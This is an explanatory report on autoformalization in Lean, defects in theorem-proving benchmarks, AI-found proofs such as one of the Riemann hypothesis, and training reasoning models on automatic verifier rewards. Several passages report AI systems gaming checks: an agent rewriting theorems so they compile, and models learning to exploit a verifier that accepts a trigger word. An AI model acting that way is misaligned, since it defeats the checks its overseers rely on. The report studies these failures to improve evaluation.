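To guard against these loopholes, the manual advises extra care with any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed, and recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and the tool checks that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that several independently written kernels accept the proof. Comparator can't detect a mistake in the trusted file.

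### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

A textbook might state the extreme value theorem as "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints included. For example, if temperature varies continuously along a metal rod, some point on the rod is at least as hot as every other. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean translations of the theorem, only one of which is faithful.

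The faithful translation assumes that the set $K$ is compact and contains at least one point, and that the function $f$ is continuous on $K$. It concludes that

$$\exists x \in K \;\; \forall y \in K: \; f(y) \le f(x),$$

or in words, that there is a point $x$ in $K$ where $f$ is at least as high as at every point $y$ in $K$.

The theorem is false without the assumption that $K$ is nonempty, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. The textbook sentence also omits this assumption, since mathematicians usually ignore the empty set without saying so. A literal translation is therefore false, and a good translator has to add the missing assumption.

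The other unfaithful translation keeps all the assumptions but swaps two phrases in the conclusion:

$$\forall y \in K \;\; \exists x \in K: \; f(y) \le f(x).$$

Now $x$ can be different for each $y$, so one can always choose $x = y$, and the statement is true of any function on any set. It holds even for $f(x) = x$ on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where the function has no maximum.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Nobody can prove the false one, so someone may look into why. The trivial one gets a proof immediately, and Lean's editor marks it with the same blue ticks as the real theorem. Someone who later needs a maximum for another proof will discover that this version doesn't supply one. But nobody uses a benchmark's theorems to prove other results, so the mistake can stay hidden there.

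### When 2 − 3 equals 0

Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions. A Lean function must return a value for every input of its type. Subtracting one natural number from another must therefore give a natural number, and Lean sets 2 − 3 = 0. Similarly, Mathlib, Lean's main shared mathematics library, sets both 2/0 and the real square root of −1 to 0.

These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent. Its minus sign stands for a slightly different function from the usual one, and library theorems include whatever conditions they need, such as a nonzero denominator. This is convenient because users don't have to prove that the denominator is nonzero every time they write a fraction. But there is a risk that people, and AI systems trained on ordinary mathematics, may read or write a formula as if it had its textbook meaning.

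In one problem from the FormalMath benchmark, $M$ is the set of numbers of the form $a^2 + 1$ and $N$ is the set of numbers of the form $b^2 - 4b + 5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers. The task is to show that $N$ contains everything in $M$ and more. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, so $b^2 - 4b$ can't go below zero.

| $b$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
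| $b^2 - 4b + 5$, ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| $b^2 - 4b + 5$, natural numbers in Lean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

$M$ is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} in both ordinary arithmetic and the Lean version. In ordinary arithmetic, $N$ contains those same numbers and also 1. In the Lean version, $N$ contains neither 1 nor 2, so $M$ contains $N$ and the statement to prove is false.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, report a subtler case. A textbook says that if a nonempty set of square matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. The unstated assumption is that the matrices are invertible. An AI translation didn't add that assumption, and Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible square matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the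 identity. Three human reviewers graded the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

### Defects in theorem-proving benchmarks

Researchers often compare AI provers on problems already translated into Lean, so a bad translation affects the scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench), including modified versions released by other groups, for a total of about 10,000 problems. Their checking programs produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, a computer could certify the defect, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other.

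Neither number is an error rate. Most findings are warnings about operations that might go wrong, including 1,518 about division by a quantity that could be zero, and many of these are harmless in context. A problem that appears in several versions can also count several times. Half of the certified defects come from ProverBench's use of axioms or of placeholders for missing proofs. The full version of FormalMath, by far the largest benchmark, had 141 certified defects in 5,560 problems, or about one for every 40. The true number of bad translations is probably higher, because the programs can't certify that a true and provable statement is the wrong one.

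One certified defect, in an earlier version of CombiBench, affected an olympiad problem about an infinite repeating word whose smallest period is $N$ letters. The translation required that no number below $N$ be a period, but it did not exclude zero. Shifting a word by zero letters always leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period and no word could meet the requirement. Contradictory assumptions imply everything, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

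Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how defects change scores by taking 20 problems with certified defects, correcting them by hand and giving both versions to two small AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the original versions, which were impossible. After correction, one prover solved three problems and the other solved two. In ProofNet, many of the bad translations were easier than the problems they came from, and repairing them lowered the provers' pass rates.

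The two effects can cancel. If 10 of a benchmark's 100 problems are impossible and 10 are trivial, a prover that solves half of the 80 sound problems also solves the 10 trivial ones and scores 50%, which matches its success rate on sound problems. But the defects lower the score of a prover that can solve 90% of sound problems to 82%, and raise the score of one that can solve 10% to 18%.

Provers sometimes expose these mistakes. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 in a collection of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement, though a bad translation that is still hard to prove won't be caught this way.

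### How people test a translation

The kernel can check a proof against a statement because both are formal. To test whether the statement is faithful, someone has to compare it with an English sentence, and no program can do that with the same certainty.

The easiest test of a translation is whether it compiles, which means that Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. Zhang and colleagues built an AI agent on the language model GPT-5.2 and had it translate 227 statements from university textbooks. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the translations that compiled but were rejected contained real errors. Across several versions of the agent, access to Lean's error messages raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that the judges rejected. Some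 of the agent's repairs made a statement compile by changing the theorem, as one would expect from Goodhart's law when compiling is the target.

Mohammad and Sheikh compared several tests on pairs of English and Lean statements, many of which they had deliberately corrupted. They adjusted most of the tests so that they wrongly flagged about 3% of faithful translations.

| Test | Unfaithful translations caught |
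|---|---|
| Does it compile? | 11% |
| Can an automatic prover prove it? | 41% |
| Does an AI judge consider it faithful? | 63% |
| Does it have the right consequences? | 90% |

In the last test, which is their own method, a language model reads the English sentence and writes probes, which are related statements that should or shouldn't follow from it. Lean then tests whether the translation behaves as predicted. On 384 translations by an AI system, the method's agreement with expert labels was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with each other at 0.81, and an AI judge agreed with the experts at 0.58.

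In the theory behind this method, Mohammad and Sheikh define a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent to the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. Taken literally, this definition makes the trivial version of the extreme value theorem faithful. Both it and the real theorem have proofs, so one can prove that the trivial version implies the real one by proving the real one and ignoring the assumption. In practice, the method gives Lean only 30 seconds per query, which is presumably too short to prove most hard theorems from scratch. In a separate equivalence check, Zhang and colleagues address this problem by requiring each proof to use the statement it starts from.

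AI judges are a reasonable alternative. The two-judge rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by Aristotle. Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other on 76% to 91% of cases, so there isn't a much better standard for judging the AI judges.

However, a judge becomes less useful as translators improve. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so only 8% are correct. This seems to have happened, roughly, when GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 that compiled, and a later review classed only four as translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage of that review, including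 of its own translations, and nobody reviewed the translations GPT-5.2 accepted. Still, the newest models probably make few mistakes on textbook statements of this kind.

Models do worse at explaining exactly what is wrong with a translation than at judging whether it is faithful. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 460 translations, shown with the relevant parts of the source. GPT-6 Astra, the best at locating defects, reached the right overall verdict about 93% of the time but found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty translations. In a separate set shown without the surrounding text, many translations could not be judged definitively because the answer depended on what the source meant by its terms. GPT-6 Astra recognized only 28.2% of these cases and usually gave a firm verdict anyway.

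Human experts, too, miss differences between a formal statement and the intended one. One linear algebra textbook uses the letter **F** for either the real or the complex numbers, and explains this well before the theorems that rely on it. ProofNet's translation of one of these theorems covered only the complex numbers. The mistranslation remained in the released benchmark until experts on a later project noticed that the real numbers were missing.

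All of these tests rely on human or model judgment, either directly or through the probes and reference translations. Lean can therefore compute a reward without further judgment only after someone has decided that the statement is the intended one. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend their method only for choosing which statements experts should review first.

### When the statement is easy to trust

Once a proof has been checked exactly, the remaining uncertainty is whether the statement is the intended one. That is usually easier to check, because a statement can be much shorter than its proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a 17-million-line proof within about a day, partly because Mathlib already contained the statement and experts had vetted it. The statement says that, apart from certain known exceptions, every zero of the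 Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2. Its only complicated part is the definition of the function, which mathematicians had already tested by proving standard facts about it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* lists several, including Euler's product formula and $\zeta(2) = \pi^2/6$. A wrong definition would almost certainly have failed one of these tests.

New definitions leave much more room for doubt, since nobody has yet proved anything else about them. The risk also grows when an AI system translates a whole theory. If a theorem depends on 50 new definitions and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40%. Every later theorem that uses a faulty definition inherits the fault, and the kernel will still accept it.

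Outside mathematics, people may not have a precise statement to translate. Engineers who wanted to prove that seL4, the core of an operating system, worked correctly first had to write down what correct behaviour was. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the engineers needed many rounds of revision to make the formal specification match what they intended.

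## Theorem proving: what a correct proof leaves out of mathematics

If a formal statement means exactly what the mathematician meant and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true. Under a score that counts proved theorems, the work is then finished. Mathematicians usually also want to know why the theorem holds, and they hope to use the argument on other problems. In the past, counting proved theorems rarely left these things out, because people who found hard proofs nearly always understood them. In 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures before anyone could explain the proofs.

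### Tao's stages of problem solving

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao writes that mathematicians aim to solve open problems, develop theories and techniques, understand the world, sustain a community, train the next generation, add to a shared body of knowledge, and make things of lasting beauty.

These goals used to advance together. Solving a hard problem often required inventing a technique, which others then learned, taught, put in textbooks and found uses for elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a proxy for the other goals, and they seldom had to state them.

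This omission was harmless while people found the proofs, because their work on the scored task also advanced the unscored ones. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) expected that AI would increasingly separate the ability to prove theorems from the reasoning needed to discover and understand the proofs.

Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to trigger Goodhart's law here. Generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, and AI companies profit from achievements that are easy to quote. The first reason seems to apply more to explanations than to formal proofs, because Lean's kernel checks a proof's logic regardless of how convincing it looks to human readers.

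Tao then takes the obvious goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and revises it four times. The original version rewards wrong proofs, which amateurs were sending to mathematicians long before AI, so the second version adds that solutions must be verified, which Lean does well. But an AI system can still produce a long, verified proof that nobody understands, including the person who asked for it. A database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-written submissions, and several submitters said they weren't qualified to check their own. The third version therefore requires explanations that other mathematicians can follow.

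Even a clear proof has little effect if no other mathematician uses it. In the fourth version, other mathematicians must also digest the result, accept it and build it into their own work. An author can encourage this but can't do it for them.

In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, the result becomes part of the standard theory of its field. Mathematicians restate it at its natural level of generality, find a better proof, and connect it to neighbouring results. For example, students now learn calculus from arguments quite unlike Newton's. Tao considers this stage the slowest, the most valuable and the one AI can speed up least. AI systems also benefit from it, because they learn from the textbooks and papers it produces.

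A computer can score the first two stages if the formal statement is right, but it has no comparable test for the other three. Tao expects "proof indigestion", in which proofs pile up faster than people can explain them, referee them or work them into textbooks.

### Counting solved problems

By Tao's first version of the goal, 2026 was by far the best year on record. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong author djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

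Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A counterexample can settle a question without explaining much, but these figures don't support the suspicion that AI systems mostly find counterexamples.

The papers in OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Knowing the total of 4,000 is useful because, as Tao complains, most public evidence about AI and mathematics leaves out the failures. But only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so readers can't learn from its false starts on the rest.

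Mathematicians' first experiences with these papers varied a lot. In a passage that theHigherGeometer shared, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

By contrast, Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his in two of OpenAI's solutions, as he describes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The trick replaces a manifold (a curved space) with a related object from another field, and he thought the two problems could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions deeply creative. He could probably see this so quickly because he already knew the trick.

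First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives better evidence than anecdotes because experts referee the answers. Each batch has ten research problems whose solutions the contributors know but have never posted online. For the second batch, the organizers tested four AI systems using models available in late May 2026. For seven of the ten problems, referees judged at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. The computing cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

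The total of seven combines the results of four systems, so any single system may have passed fewer. The referees judged exposition as well as correctness, and Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Solvers to Research* that the project also evaluates attribution separately. First Proof therefore covers the first three of Tao's stages. It can't cover the last two because the contributors already had proofs and the field gained little to absorb.

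### The Riemann proof and how people checked it

Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers at a known average rate. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that their count never strays too far from what that rate predicts, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge released a four-page announcement and a formal proof, but no proof written for people to read. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts about 17 million lines of Lean code in the formal proof, spread over 175,187 files.

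The announcement gave the written draft's length as more than 250,000 pages, and others repeated the figure, including Cutts (2026) in *AI is turning math into a science*. A few days later Alpöge said the number had been a joke. According to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), he apologized and the mathematical result stands. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages but gives no source.

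The formal proof's length isn't a good guide to the theorem's difficulty either. Alpöge wrote that he made the proof long on purpose, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the proof within a day because they didn't need to understand it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers ran on an exported copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere.

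On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter formal proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein puts it at about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. By the next day he had run the compact edition through six kernels, and all accepted it.

Cutts estimates that reading the original 17 million lines at an ordinary pace would take more than 13 working years. At the same pace, the compact edition would take about 16 working days. These times cover only looking over every line, and dense code is much slower to read than English.

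### What mathematicians could learn from it

The announcement did contain mathematical ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes its account of the main one. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which certain functions replace whole numbers, and Stepanov later found a new argument for it. That argument uses multiplicity, which roughly means that a function is zero several times over at the same point. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating the function, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

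Alpöge found a toy problem where two ideas could be combined, and guided the work on the real problem towards a similar setting. They then looked at chains of theta lifts, in which each lift imitates multiplicity. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that, for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, the chain should have length $\sqrt{X}$. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

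An online atlas by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps. The first concerns sums that compare the primes up to $x$ with their expected pattern. For any small positive $\varepsilon$, the proof constructs a combination $G_P$ of these sums with

$$G_P(x) \le x^{1/2 + 9\varepsilon}$$

at every point of certain windows, each running from some number $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$. These windows occur arbitrarily far out, and the chains of theta lifts are among the tools for proving the bound.

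The next step is to show that this ceiling rules out any zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the primes deviate from their expected pattern by amounts that grow roughly like $x^{0.6}$, which is $10^{12}$ at $x = 10^{20}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the ceiling there is only about $1.5 \times 10^{10}$. The actual argument has to rule out such zeros using only the windows. Finally, the relevant zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line with real part 1/2, so if there are none to the right of that line, there are none to the left either.

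So within days, a specialist could learn the proof's overall plan and see that nearly all the difficulty lies in the first of its three steps. Experts already understood the other two fairly well. Because the proof is in Lean, a reader can also trace exactly what any step depends on. That is often impossible with a proof on paper, where the author may have left out steps that seemed obvious.

But people still lacked an explanation of why the bound in the first step holds. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, produced with the help of three AI systems and dated two days after the announcement, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has done much to promote Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

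### Understanding as the product of mathematics

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a quotation from the geometer William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Tao quotes a similar passage from Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, in which Thurston says that mathematicians succeed when they enable people to think more clearly and effectively about mathematics.

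Early in his career, Thurston proved several striking results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, faster than others could absorb them. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and some advised students to stay away because Thurston was cleaning it out. In the essay he says that many interesting questions remained. He partly blamed his own papers, which were hard to follow for anyone who didn't already share his way of thinking. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he worked much harder to help others learn the background and the methods, and that field grew.

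In the foliations episode, a human wrote correct proofs and understood them, so the problem isn't specific to AI. The episode also suggests that proving many theorems in a short time can reduce the number of people who understand a subject, at least for a while.

Some people go further and say that a derivation no one can understand isn't fully a proof. Cutts recounts that a year before the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said he wouldn't regard a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof at all, and added, "I just don't care that that exists."

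De Toffoli and Duede give a philosophical argument for a similar view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. A proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves. This, they argue, requires the proof to be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, anyone who proved a new theorem also had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and passing on those ideas sustained the discipline. A formal proof can establish a theorem without conveying those ideas.

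The claim about taking someone's word is open to challenge. Anyone with a suitable computer can run the checks on the Riemann proof, and many people did. They have to trust a few short programs and their hardware, but not Alpöge or Anthropic. By contrast, the published proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, takes up well over 10,000 journal pages. Hardly anyone has read it all, and most mathematicians who use the theorem take experts' word for it.

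Intelligible arguments can also be wrong. When Alpöge made his announcement, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo was working on a separate 940-page manuscript on the same hypothesis, which he said was far from ready. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI coding agents translated the manuscript into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Human readers might have needed months or years to establish this.

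The point about ideas is stronger. Klowden and Tao note that a good proof usually comes with a story about which part matters most, what is new and what is routine. This story isn't part of the formal argument, but readers use it to judge whether the method would work elsewhere and whether a mistake is fatal or easy to repair. Readers of a formal proof have little need to judge mistakes, since the kernel has already ruled them out, but they still need to know whether the method would work elsewhere.

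### Definitions and concepts

In April 2026, before the autumn's results, Bessis argued that proofs had never been the hardest part of mathematics. His main example is Theorem 0.5, from one of his own preprints. Once the preliminaries were in place, the theorem was straightforward to state, and proving it took only a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like Theorem 0.5" and finding definitions that made it easy to express.

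Bessis never submitted the preprint to a journal, though others cited it dozens of times and its definitions ended up in a 700-page book. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that result made his reputation. He thinks inventing the definitions was better mathematics than settling the conjecture.

Negative numbers are a much older example of a concept that simplified a subject. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi didn't work with them, so he sorted linear and quadratic equations into six types and gave a method for each. He had to treat $x^2 + 10x = 39$ and $x^2 + 21 = 10x$ as different kinds of problem. Negative numbers let us write both as $ax^2 + bx + c = 0$ and use one formula. A proof checker would have accepted al-Khwarizmi's methods because they were correct, but it wouldn't have revealed that negative numbers could unite them.

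A game that scores proofs of fixed statements gives no credit for a new definition unless it helps prove one of those statements. In their survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, Jiang and colleagues list generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for further work.

Bessis's example leaves open whether AI systems can find good concepts. They may need new ones to prove hard theorems, and useful concepts could be buried in the Riemann proof. Alpöge seems to think better concepts are still missing. McBurnett quotes him as saying that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment".

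### What the truth is worth by itself

Defenders of the Riemann proof can reply that knowing the answer is already a large gain. Yates points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". All of them now hold without the "if". One, which Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976, concerns $\pi(x)$, the number of primes up to $x$, and its standard estimate $\text{li}(x)$. For every $x \ge 2657$,

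$$|\pi(x) - \text{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}.$$

When $x$ is a trillion, the right-hand side is about 1.1 million. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, so the estimate is off by at most 0.003%.

Another result concerns Gary Miller's test from the 1970s for whether a number $n$ is prime, which checks a list of small numbers for evidence that $n$ has factors. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, it is enough to try the numbers up to $2(\ln n)^2$, which is about 106,000 when $n$ has 100 digits. A programmer can now rely on this guarantee without reading the proof.

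Such gains are probably modest in practice. Most number theorists already believed the hypothesis, and programmers had other reliable ways to test for primes. Many number theorists hoped for a method that would explain the primes and help with other problems, and they don't have one yet.

Knowing only whether a conjecture is true is more useful when experts disagree or have guessed wrong. De Toffoli and Duede mention that in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős. Even if mathematicians learn nothing else from a disproof like that, they can stop trying to prove something false.

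### Whether explanation can come later

Another reply is that mathematicians have always tidied up proofs after finding them. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula solves fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots. The argument had a gap, and most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824. Students today usually learn it from Évariste Galois's slightly later theory, which also explains which equations can be solved this way.

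The compact edition of the Riemann proof already has less than 1/200 as many lines as the original. But line count is only a proxy for simplicity, and minimizing it can make code harder to follow. That is presumably why Sernau and colleagues also made a readable edition, which is about four times as long as the compact one.

AI systems under human direction have done much of the explaining since then. Rubinstein followed the 265-page guide with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in writing a 73-page account that lists the steps it takes on trust. In *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Dunn (2026) had another AI model build an interactive introduction, though only one of its eight chapters is about the proof. People also want human explanations. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds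 of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof.

Tao, writing in August, called AI's record at explaining proofs "decidedly mixed". Its explanations often dwelt on trivial steps and passed quickly over the new ones. He expects this to improve, but warns that an explanation can be too smooth. Human authors who struggle with a step tend to leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a difficult paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. An AI system trained to write explanations that readers rate as clear might remove this useful friction.

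AI systems might also use the ideas so that people don't need to. McBurnett reports that the company Axiom extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis within ten days of the announcement, though the result still depends on three published theorems. Writing about OpenAI's 372 problems in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find all sorts of uses for them. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

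How much that exception matters depends on why someone wants an explanation. People who want one because it leads to further theorems may need it less as AI systems get better at extending proofs by themselves. People who agree with Thurston see explanation as the purpose of mathematics, so having a machine understand the proof for them isn't enough.

Tao proposes that journals publish a result only if its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can explain be considered incomplete even if a computer has verified it. This would give authors a strong reason to explain their proofs. If the rule applied to every kind of release, though, it would have kept the Riemann proof private, and everyone who has since shortened, mapped or explained that proof started from the public Lean files. It would probably be better to let people post verified proofs at once,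 labeled as proofs nobody can explain yet, and to save journal publication and most of the credit for proofs that someone can explain.

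## Software and reasoning models: rewards from automatic checks

AI companies use scores to train models as well as to compare them. In mathematics and software, the score often comes from a verifier that compares a model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody has to grade the answers by hand, so a company can train on as many checkable problems as it can collect.

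### How the training works

The training starts with a language model that can already solve some of the problems. As Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, the usual algorithm has the model write several answers to the same problem. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The verifier gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. With a group of eight answers, the algorithm then computes

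$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

and adjusts the model so that answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ become less likely. Then it moves on to the next problem.

Suppose two of the eight answers pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets +1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, all the rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

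The algorithm uses only the verifier's verdicts. A correct answer reached by muddled reasoning gets the same +1.73 as one reached by clear reasoning, and so does a wrong answer that the verifier accepts by mistake.

Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example because the model wrote 0.5 and the key has 1/2. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Software tests more often err by accepting incorrect code, because they try only some of the possible inputs.

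Random mistakes can do surprisingly little damage. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.7. Correct answers still receive more reward on average, so in theory the model learns more slowly but still learns. When Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, one model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when the verdicts were right. Another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

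A model can learn to trigger a verifier's mistakes if they are systematic rather than random. Egashira and colleagues built verifiers that accepted any answer containing a certain word. With one such word, the model ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. With a different word, it levelled off at 64.3%. When the word worked only half the time, the model didn't adopt it.

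### What software tests leave out

A software test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. A large project may have thousands of tests, which cover some of the behaviour its developers want. Tests usually don't check whether other people can read the code, or whether a change alters more than it needs to and how well it fits the rest of the project. They also miss faults on inputs that nobody thought to test.

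Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give an example from a C++ program. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it wherever the program prints one. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. No test of the program's current output can detect this mistake, because the warnings look the same on screen either way. But if a developer later changes the function to save warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each long warning.

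How much this matters depends on how often a project would accept a change that passes its tests. Lu and colleagues point to experiments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's first comparison was small, with 18 tasks, one model and its own staff as reviewers. For a larger one, published in March 2026, it recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three well-known Python projects. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI.

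The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were because the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem, which the tests had missed.

Maintainers' judgments also vary. METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

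METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The models were at a disadvantage, though, because they got only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a change after criticism. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

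SWE-bench Verified also had the opposite fault, because some of its tests rejected good changes. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real change to one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its change must then pass hidden tests that the old code fails and hidden tests that check whether everything else still works. OpenAI assembled this version in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and threw out those with faulty tests or descriptions.

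In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't reliably solve. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

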